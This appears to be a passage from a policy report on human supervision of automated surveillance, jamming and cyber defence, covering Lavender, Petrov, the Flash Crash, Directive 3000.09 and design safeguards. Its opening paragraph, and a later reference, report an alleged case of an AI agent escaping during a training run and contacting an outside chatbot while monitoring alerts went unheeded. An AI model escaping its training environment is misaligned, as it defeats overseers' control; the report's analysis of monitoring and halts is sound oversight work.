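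On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. The court has not yet tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI had cut its detection time from weeks to minutes, and the remaining delay was between the alert and the decision to intervene, so faster detection could have shortened the run by a few minutes at most.

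### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most serious allegation of thin supervision in surveillance concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

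The Israeli army denied this, telling the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army and the anonymous officers it employed disagree about how careful the review was, and outsiders can't tell who is right because they have no access to the system or its logs.

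If the officers are right, supervision was thin even though a human was in the loop for each decision. They also said that an internal check of several hundred cases had found Lavender correct about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking a person's sex would remove any women among them, but it would not catch a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant.

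The technology did not require such haste, since a list of suspects allows more time for checking than a missile in its last seconds of flight. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take 6,167 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in 16 working days. Some targets might have moved in that time, which may justify hurrying over some of the names during a war, but a person whom the system places at his family home is likely to return there the next night.

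A longer check would help only if the analyst also had evidence other than the data behind the rating.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

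Petrov had only minutes, but he had information from outside the system. He had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. Ground radars, which work differently from the satellites, detected nothing. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't entirely trust it. His job was to report, so he could intervene with a telephone call, and the satellites couldn't launch anything by themselves.

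The number of missiles was strong evidence. Suppose Petrov had first thought an attack and a fault equally likely. If only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles, but half of all faults would produce a handful of false launches, the probability of an attack falls to

**(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2%**

He could reason this way, at least roughly, because he knew what a real attack should look like. In the alleged 20-second check on Lavender, the officer saw a name and a rating, but knew of no way to tell a wrong name from a right one.

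Petrov's one success can't show how often officers are right to overrule a computer, although people often cite it as proof that a human should be in the loop. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. A small strike on the Soviet leadership might also have begun with a few missiles, and in that case his best argument would have led him to the wrong conclusion. The more modest lesson is that he could judge the warning because he had time to check it against a second sensor.

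### Interference with civilian signals

Collision-warning systems in airliners listen for radio signals from other aircraft and tell the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings about aircraft that weren't there. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing later that month that the US Navy and the Secret Service had apparently caused the false warnings by testing counter-drone equipment, even though the Federal Aviation Administration had warned them about the frequencies. A senator's statement is weaker evidence than a published technical investigation, so an older case is a better guide.

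In January 2007, two US Navy ships in San Diego harbour jammed radio signals during an exercise to practise for a loss of communications. They also jammed satellite navigation across much of the city without realising it. New Scientist's *GPS chaos* (2011) reports that emergency pagers at a naval hospital stopped working and that the harbour's system for guiding boats failed. The jamming lasted about two hours, but it took three days to find its source.

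Sailors were operating these jammers themselves, so more human control over each transmission would not have helped. They could have switched the jammers off in seconds if someone had told them what was happening on shore. But the harbour staff and the hospital didn't know that the Navy was the cause, so they had no reason to phone the ships. Here too, the supervisors lacked information, which in electronic warfare often has to come from people who don't know there is a supervisor.

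If the jammer had changed frequency every few seconds, as an automatic one might, each civilian system would have failed briefly and recovered. The harbour staff might have blamed their own equipment, and an investigator would have had no steady signal to trace.

### When two automatic systems respond to each other

All of these failures began with one side's equipment or people. When two opposing forces both respond automatically, each side's response triggers the other's, and a small mistake can grow without anyone deciding to escalate.

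Suppose ships from two countries are watching each other near a disputed island. Country A's jammer mistakes one of B's navigation radars for a missile radar and jams it. B's system detects the jamming and jams A in return. If A answers with *a* times the strength it detects and B with *b* times, then after *n* rounds

**strength = starting strength × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ**

If A answers at 80% and B at 150%, the product is 1.2, and the jamming grows even though A answers with less than it receives. If each round takes ten seconds, eight rounds pass in the 80 seconds that the supervisor in the earlier example needs to intervene, and the jamming becomes 4.3 times as strong. If B answered at 110% instead, the product would be 0.88, and the jamming would fall to about a third of its starting strength over those eight rounds. A can't predict which will happen, because it doesn't know *b*.

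Real jammers soon reach their maximum power, so the growth in power can't last long. The greater danger is that a system that can't jam any harder might respond in a different way, for example by jamming other radars or passing the position of the enemy's jammer to a missile battery. Designers can rule this out with standing limits, but only in their own side's systems.

Cyber defence carries a similar risk if it acts outside the network it protects. Intruders often route an attack through computers they have taken over in other countries. Software that automatically disables the apparent source of an attack might therefore disable a hospital's server in a neutral country, or a computer that a third country's military relies on. The Army's IRON project, by contrast, is meant to act on its own network, where a mistake is much less likely to look like an attack on someone else.

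### Jamming a warning radar

The greatest concern is interference with the radars and satellites that warn of nuclear attack. An attacker would want to blind them first, so a country that loses its radar has to consider that missiles may follow.

Suppose B's officers think there is one chance in a thousand that A will attack in the next hour. If A were about to attack, it would blind the radar 90% of the time. If it weren't, the radar would go blind in only one hour in a thousand, because of a fault or an accident. When the radar goes blind, the probability of an attack rises to

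**(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 47%**

If automatic jammers caused blackouts in 5% of hours, the same calculation would give about 2%. The officers would stay calmer, but a real attacker could then blind the radar without causing much alarm. Rare accidental blackouts are also dangerous, because they look like attacks.

The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 included attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear policy of 2020 had a similar clause about attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. Neither document makes clear whether a few minutes of jamming would count as such an attack. This vagueness may deter opponents from coming close to one, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what a jammer may do by itself.

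In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, argues that the same equipment often serves both nuclear and conventional war. A country might attack an opponent's satellites or radars to win a conventional fight, while the opponent sees preparation for a nuclear one. A radar that warns of nuclear attack may also help to track conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a conventional reason to jam it. The person who writes the jammer's limits may not know about the radar's nuclear role.

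There is little direct evidence of how automatic systems would behave in such a crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, described a wargame among experts in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single wargame can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

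### The Flash Crash

In financial markets, automatic systems have responded to each other faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two regulators involved, explains how this happened.

An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. Volume was high, but almost no one wanted to keep the contracts they bought. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts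 but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds, and buyers began to return. Many shares continued to fall, some to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The program followed its owner's instructions, and presumably most of the high-speed traders' programs did too. The danger came from the programs interacting, which no single firm could have discovered by testing its own software. The same applies to the two ships, because each navy can measure how its own jammer responds to a recorded signal but can't borrow the other navy's jammer and run the two together.

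In a second case, staff had the authority and the means to intervene, but they misunderstood the fault and made it worse. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began to send unwanted orders on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

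The Flash Crash is an imperfect comparison for war. The exchanges could pause trading for everyone and cancel the worst trades afterwards. No comparable authority can pause a confrontation between two navies, and a collision at sea can't be reversed. Falling prices also attract bargain buyers, who can slow the fall, but jamming a radar doesn't draw in anyone with an interest in de-escalation.

In other ways, the comparison overstates the danger in war. Traders' programs all receive the same price within a fraction of a second. Military systems detect each other through noisy sensors, often miss what the other side does, and may not be set to respond to it. Most will be out of contact with an opponent nearly all the time. A fast loop needs two systems that can detect each other and are both set to respond without approval. Neither country has to set its systems that way.

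### Slow politics and reversible effects

Sceptics about accidental escalation reply that people still decide whether to go to war. A jammer may respond in milliseconds, but a president takes hours or days to decide on a military strike and can decide against it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. The drone had no crew, and restraint is easier when nobody has been killed.

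Public opinion research also gives some support to this view. In survey experiments, Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber-attack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. Many cyber and electronic effects are also reversible. If a jammer stops after two minutes and nobody was relying on the signal, there may be no harm to retaliate for.

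Even physical damage to a warning radar need not lead to disaster. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, which worried American officials, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The case is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia therefore had no reason to think the attack was the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russian officers might have interpreted the same damage very differently if the United States had caused it during a crisis.

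In both the survey and the case of Iran, people knew roughly what had happened. After a fast exchange between machines, leaders may not know which side started it, and each side's logs will show its own system responding to the other's. A minister who reads that the enemy jammed four radars in a minute may reasonably conclude that the jamming was planned, even if all four were automatic responses to her own navy's jammer. If nobody tells her this, she can still make the wrong decision after a week of deliberation.

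Reversing an effect also doesn't undo the conclusions people drew from it. When a radar comes back on, its crew still don't know why it went off. Their side may send submarines to sea or move missiles out of their bases as a precaution, and the other side will see those movements without knowing the reason. Two minutes of jamming could lead to an alert that lasts for weeks.

The argument that relies on politics being slow is weakest when leaders must decide quickly. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. Suppose detecting it takes five minutes, checking the warning and reaching the president takes ten, and carrying out an order takes another ten. That leaves the president five minutes to decide. Automatic jamming that blinds a warning radar for five minutes is reversible, but it would use up all of that time.

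## Which rules require a human supervisor?

Very few rules require a person to supervise automated surveillance, cyber defence or jamming while it runs. The main American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover most surveillance and cyber defence systems, and it exempts many autonomous jammers from its strictest review. Broader principles for military AI cover all three fields, but they are vague, and officials can often neglect them without breaking a binding rule.

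### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. It does not require a human in the loop. A commander might apply this judgment by approving each shot, by watching the weapon and stopping it when necessary, or by deciding where and when to switch it on.

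The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a force uses the weapon. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship may have seconds to fire and a patrol may have an hour. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon allows too little judgment.

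Operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different three have to approve it again before troops use it. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

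- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at equipment such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

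In an operator-supervised weapon, the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This means she must be able to intervene in less time than the harm takes to become permanent. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to a test of human-on-the-loop supervision, but it applies to the weapon's design, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the operator is awake or has a working display at any given time.

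Autonomous jammers can skip the senior review without a human supervisor, because the fourth exemption doesn't require one. By contrast, a gun that shoots down rockets over a base qualifies for an exemption only if an operator can stop it. The earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of what the fourth exemption covers. The 2023 version dropped the example but kept the exemption, so jamming equipment probably still qualifies.

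### Outside the directive, or only exempt from review

Exempt weapons still have to follow the rest of the directive, but it does not apply at all to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. These exclusions cover most of the surveillance and cyber defence in this field.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
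| Camera on an unarmed drone that flags vehicles | No, because the platform is unarmed | No |
| Software that isolates computers | No, because it is a cyberspace capability | No |
| Receiver that only identifies radars | No, unless it is part of a weapon | No |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to jam | Yes, if it counts as a weapon | No, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone that bombs a vehicle an operator has selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
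| Munition that finds and destroys radars by itself | Yes | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |

The exempt jammer must go through realistic tests against an opponent who adapts. Lawyers must review it, and its operators need training and a clear way to switch it off. The people running the programme must also record why it doesn't need senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 requires none of this for the isolation software, although other Pentagon rules on security and testing may apply.

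The directive doesn't define "unarmed", so officials could disagree about whether the term covers a drone that carries a jammer but no explosives. The drone is presumably armed if the jammer counts as a weapon.

The 2023 version also changed the exclusions and the waiver clause. The 2012 version excluded unarmed platforms only if they were uncrewed, and it had no general exclusion for systems that are not weapons. It let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The current clause omits that restriction, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon.

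### When surveillance feeds a weapon

The camera that looks for rocket launchers is outside the directive as long as it only flags vehicles. If its software sent targets straight to an armed drone, which then attacked them without an operator choosing any, the camera and drone together would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. They could then need senior review, even though the camera's software had not changed.

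The case that matters most today falls between these two, with a person approving the target before the drone attacks. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track, identify and rank possible targets by itself, provided an operator decides which to attack. It sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't require the operator to see any evidence from outside the system. The twenty-second check that Israeli officers described for Lavender would arguably be enough for an American weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

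The selection can also go out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. An operator may select this formation as a "specific target group", but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the drones would still be attacking the group the operator selected or choosing new targets themselves.

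Software that plans an operation or advises a commander also fits poorly into categories designed for weapons, as Just Security points out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of a weapon system to include the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would stop a programme from avoiding review by putting target selection in one product and the explosive in another. It would also cover much ordinary software, since a map or a database can influence what a force attacks.

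The US military expects to rely more on such software. An unpublished April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine anticipates a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Humans would then be on the loop rather than in it. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the doctrine's forecast, since the official was describing current practice.

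### The overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There is no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest known text.

The memorandum applies more broadly than the directive. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This requirement covers AI in surveillance, cyber defence and electronic warfare, and closely resembles human-on-the-loop supervision. But it doesn't require anyone to use that ability, so an agency could claim to comply with an unstaffed console. It also sets no time limit, so an agency might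 comply by reading the log the next morning.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. CrowdStrike's customers had no such protection in 2024, when they couldn't delay the faulty update. The clause protects a commander from a supplier who switches off her defences during a war, but it also means that the people who know the software best can't stop it for her without permission.

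The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance, and ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. It also ordered a classified annex, which may contain stricter rules on supervision that the public can't read. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying only lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but like the "any lawful use" rule in the dispute with Anthropic, this gives no protection against surveillance that the law permits.

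The Pentagon also has a general AI principle, adopted in 2020, that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

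Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that an official can fall short of the tenets without breaking a rule because they are a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a binding instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. This puts a human in the loop for code. An engineer would have to approve an agent's fix for a flaw in an airfield's fuel software, but the instruction doesn't seem to apply if the agent disconnects the fuel server instead, which might do more harm.

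### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an action, and have a fail-safe that restores manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

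These provisions would give a supervisor some of the information and means she needs, but apparently no minimum time to use them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill also doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The bill's most useful part may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss can reveal a fault like the one in the Patriot's missile criteria before anyone dies, but only if crews report it.

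The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would have the Pentagon's independent test office check that they work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A committee's draft has no legal force until both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, and the supervision rules could change or disappear before then. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that only the Senate version of the bill included a related section creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. That command would have its own authority over operational testing. Because it would also be in charge of spreading the use of autonomous systems, it would have a reason to be lenient when testing them.

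The Pentagon is already planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The statement doesn't mention human supervision.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's policy also does not require a supervisor in every case. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that this involvement could consist of limits set beforehand, and argued that real-time supervision might be an inappropriate restriction when, for example, a ship has to defend itself against a hypersonic missile. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged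 the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

The ministry's ethical principles apply more widely, to any military system that uses AI, and require clearly defined means of human control throughout the system's life. They cover isolation software and surveillance cameras, which the American directive leaves out, but the ministry can still decide whether control means a person at a screen or a list of limits.

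NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI similarly cover AI in general. The governability principle requires that a system allow appropriate interaction with people and let them disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, so an ally that fields a jammer without an off switch breaks its commitment but does not violate a treaty. They also offer little guidance on simple scripts that use no AI, even one that can isolate a thousand computers.

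The United Nations talks cover only weapons. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security described modest progress and attributed much of the delay to disagreement about definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons.

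The draft text that delegates discussed in 2024 and 2025 describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. Neither an unarmed camera nor software that isolates computers on its owner's network would fit this description. A jammer might "engage" a radar, but a treaty is unlikely to cover jammers because the mandate includes the word "lethal". Any agreement would therefore probably exclude most surveillance, cyber defence and electronic warfare systems unless they were part of a weapon.

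The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union gives states entire freedom over their military radio installations, but requires them, so far as possible, to follow rules on distress calls and harmful interference. The treaty therefore supports the practice of putting distress channels on the taboo list, but it does not require anyone to supervise a jammer.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

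The law of armed conflict regulates effects more than technology. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

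A cyber or electronic operation can count as an attack because of its effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats a cyber operation as an attack if its users could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. The legal experts who wrote the manual disagreed about operations that only stop something from working. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that disabling a computer network can be an attack even if nothing breaks.

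Isolating a laptop on the defender's own network is not an attack, because it is not violence against anyone. Whether shutting down an enemy air-defence computer for an hour is an attack is disputed. Making the pumps at a power station destroy themselves clearly is one. Lawyers have not traditionally counted ordinary jamming of radio communications as an attack, but jamming that a force expects to bring an explosive drone down on a town is much harder to exclude.

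Some duties apply even when there is no attack. The protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which would include jamming near a hospital. Its member states must also check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Software that chooses targets could be a "means or method" even if it isn't a weapon, so the review may cover systems that Directive 3000.09 excludes. For American counter-drone equipment, however, legal reviews of weapons should now take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and passive sensors won't face extensive review, ExecutiveGov reports. Yet a sensor that misidentifies a friendly drone as hostile can still cause a jammer to bring that drone down.

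No rule in the protocol explicitly requires a person to watch an autonomous system. But an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and somebody has to be able to notice this and act on it. Some lawyers infer from this a duty to supervise. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that nobody can feasibly review a missile interception that lasts four seconds. That is true of the interception itself, but the people who set up the system had months to choose its limits and could feasibly take many more precautions.

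### Who is responsible?

Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it doesn't divide the responsibility between them. In 2019 the states in the UN talks agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine.

That principle doesn't make the supervisor guilty whenever the machine makes a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have also accepted recklessness. An officer who sees that a jammer is blocking ambulance radios and deliberately lets it continue could face prosecution, but one who had half a second to react and a misleading display has probably committed no crime.

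Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can also be criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous systems, because software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. It could still apply to a commander who knew that her staff were using a system unlawfully.

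The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer was on duty, so victims may get compensation without proving that anyone meant to harm them. State responsibility also suggests that an inquiry should look beyond the supervisor to the people who chose her staffing, display and orders. Otherwise, a force could appoint a supervisor mainly to have somebody to blame.

### The civilian contrast

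The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific about the supervisor. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in border control and critical infrastructure. The people who oversee them must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
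- intervene or stop it safely

The first three concern information, and the last two concern authority and means. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. None of these rules sets a time limit in seconds, but a supervisor who has no time to interpret the output lacks an ability the law requires her to have.

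The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's camera that flags people near a border can therefore be exempt from Article 14, while a similar camera used by border police may be covered. The Act also treats civilian cyber defence more lightly, because its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components for critical infrastructure.

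Civilian rules can also be easy to waive. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose work includes border surveillance, has a policy requiring human oversight of high-impact AI. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the policy, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide rules and the reasons are documented.

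### Should weapons-style review cover these fields?

The argument for extending the review is that its present boundaries depend more on the type of equipment than on the harm it can cause. A surveillance error can lead to a strike, and a jammer can cut off an ambulance service. For example, two systems may use the same receiver to look for the same enemy radar. The one that destroys the radar may need approval from senior officials twice, while the one that jams it needs none, even if it operates unsupervised beside a civilian airport.

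A senior review would also require someone to ask early whether the supervisor has enough time and information. Adding a separate off switch for each rule is cheaper while engineers are still designing the software than after it is running on 100,000 computers.

The main objection is the amount of work. If all 300 or so of the Pentagon's AI projects needed two senior reviews each, officials would need nearly two and a half years to complete the 600 reviews at a rate of one every working day. Directive 3000.09 also requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms or intended environment change substantially, and cyber defences may change every week. Intruders could exploit a new flaw long before three senior officials could meet. Reviewers with that many reviews to do would probably also start approving papers they hadn't read.

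Most actions in these fields are also far easier to reverse than a missile launch. Requiring the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a script that blocks an internet address for thirty minutes would be excessive. And a review before fielding can't guarantee supervision years later if the unit has lost half its analysts.

A more practical rule would base the review on what the system is allowed to do. Software that only makes reversible changes to its owner's network could go through ordinary testing. Senior officials would review systems that can act on other people's networks, jam satellite navigation or emergency services, or pass targets to a weapon without an independent check. They would approve limits on what each system may do, and engineers could then update the software within those limits without seeking approval again.

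This would depend on honest classification. Programme managers who want to avoid a delay have a reason to call an action reversible. Even Kang and colleagues, who had no such reason, put nearly the same action in two different categories. Someone outside the programme would have to classify the actions, and would need to know how long each takes to reverse on a real network.

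## How can supervision be designed and tested?

Designers can make supervision effective by limiting how much harm the machine can do before the supervisor stops it. Commanders can test supervision by planting errors and counting how many the supervisor catches, as airports have long done with baggage screeners. Most public evidence for the design measures comes from software companies reporting on their own work.

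### Before the machine runs everywhere

Standing limits act first and prevent harm that comes too quickly for a veto, such as a jammer's first burst on a distress channel. The machine can check a limit in microseconds, so the drawback is mostly reduced coverage, because the machine can't act against an enemy who uses a forbidden frequency. Limits also depend on what their designers foresaw. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes command systems that act by themselves once every component reports "go", and warns of the risk when events fall outside the preset parameters. Even when every check passes, the designers may have chosen the wrong checks. For example, the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 met the computer's criteria for a missile.

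Staged release gives a new rule or model to a small part of the force or network first, so that a fault appears there before it can spread. CrowdStrike already released its sensor program this way before the 2024 outage, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But TechTarget reports that it sent settings updates, like the one that crashed Windows, to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that these updates now go out in what a CrowdStrike executive called "concentric rings", and that customers can choose to receive them early or late. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems. A base could try a new rule on office laptops for a day before sending it to the fuel server.

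The first group has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If a faulty update crashes one computer in 500, a group of 100 has an 82% chance of showing no crash at all. A group of about 1,500 would reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, laptops may not reveal a fault that affects only servers. Everyone outside the first group also waits longer for protection.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 and then started a programme to release configuration changes in phases, with automatic rollback if something goes wrong. Both outages followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and that the second affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

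On 20 February 2026, a change made under that programme caused another outage. Engineers were automating the removal of customers' address ranges, a risky manual task (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare announced in May that the programme was complete and the network stronger (*Code Orange*, 2026). The February outage shows why safety measures need to be tested as carefully as the systems they protect.

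### While the machine runs

A cap on the rate of actions limits the damage from a fault that gets through the earlier stages, but it slows the response when a real attack spreads faster than the cap allows. Designers can make the cap more selective by applying it to each unit. For example, the software might be allowed to isolate no more than a tenth of any squadron's computers. An attacker then couldn't trick it into disconnecting a whole squadron, but if the squadron really is infected, at least nine-tenths of its computers stay connected until someone lifts the cap.

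An automatic halt stops the machine when its behaviour leaves the expected range. It is useful when a supervisor is looking elsewhere or slow to decide, as OpenAI's staff allegedly were in September 2026, when a training run continued for two hours after an alert. Suppose isolation software normally isolates four computers an hour, at random times. If the halt is set at 12 an hour, chance alone will trigger it about once every six or seven weeks, which is tolerable. But a real attack will also push the count to 12, and the halt will then disable the base's automatic defence when it is most needed.

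A better halt responds to signs of harm, such as the fuel server no longer responding to requests. CrowdStrike says its sensor now detects when a computer keeps crashing and switches to a safe mode without waiting for a person. This addresses the worst problem in the 2024 outage, which was that staff couldn't reach the crashed computers. The company gives no figures on how often the feature has worked. If safe mode offers less protection, attackers have a reason to cause crashes.

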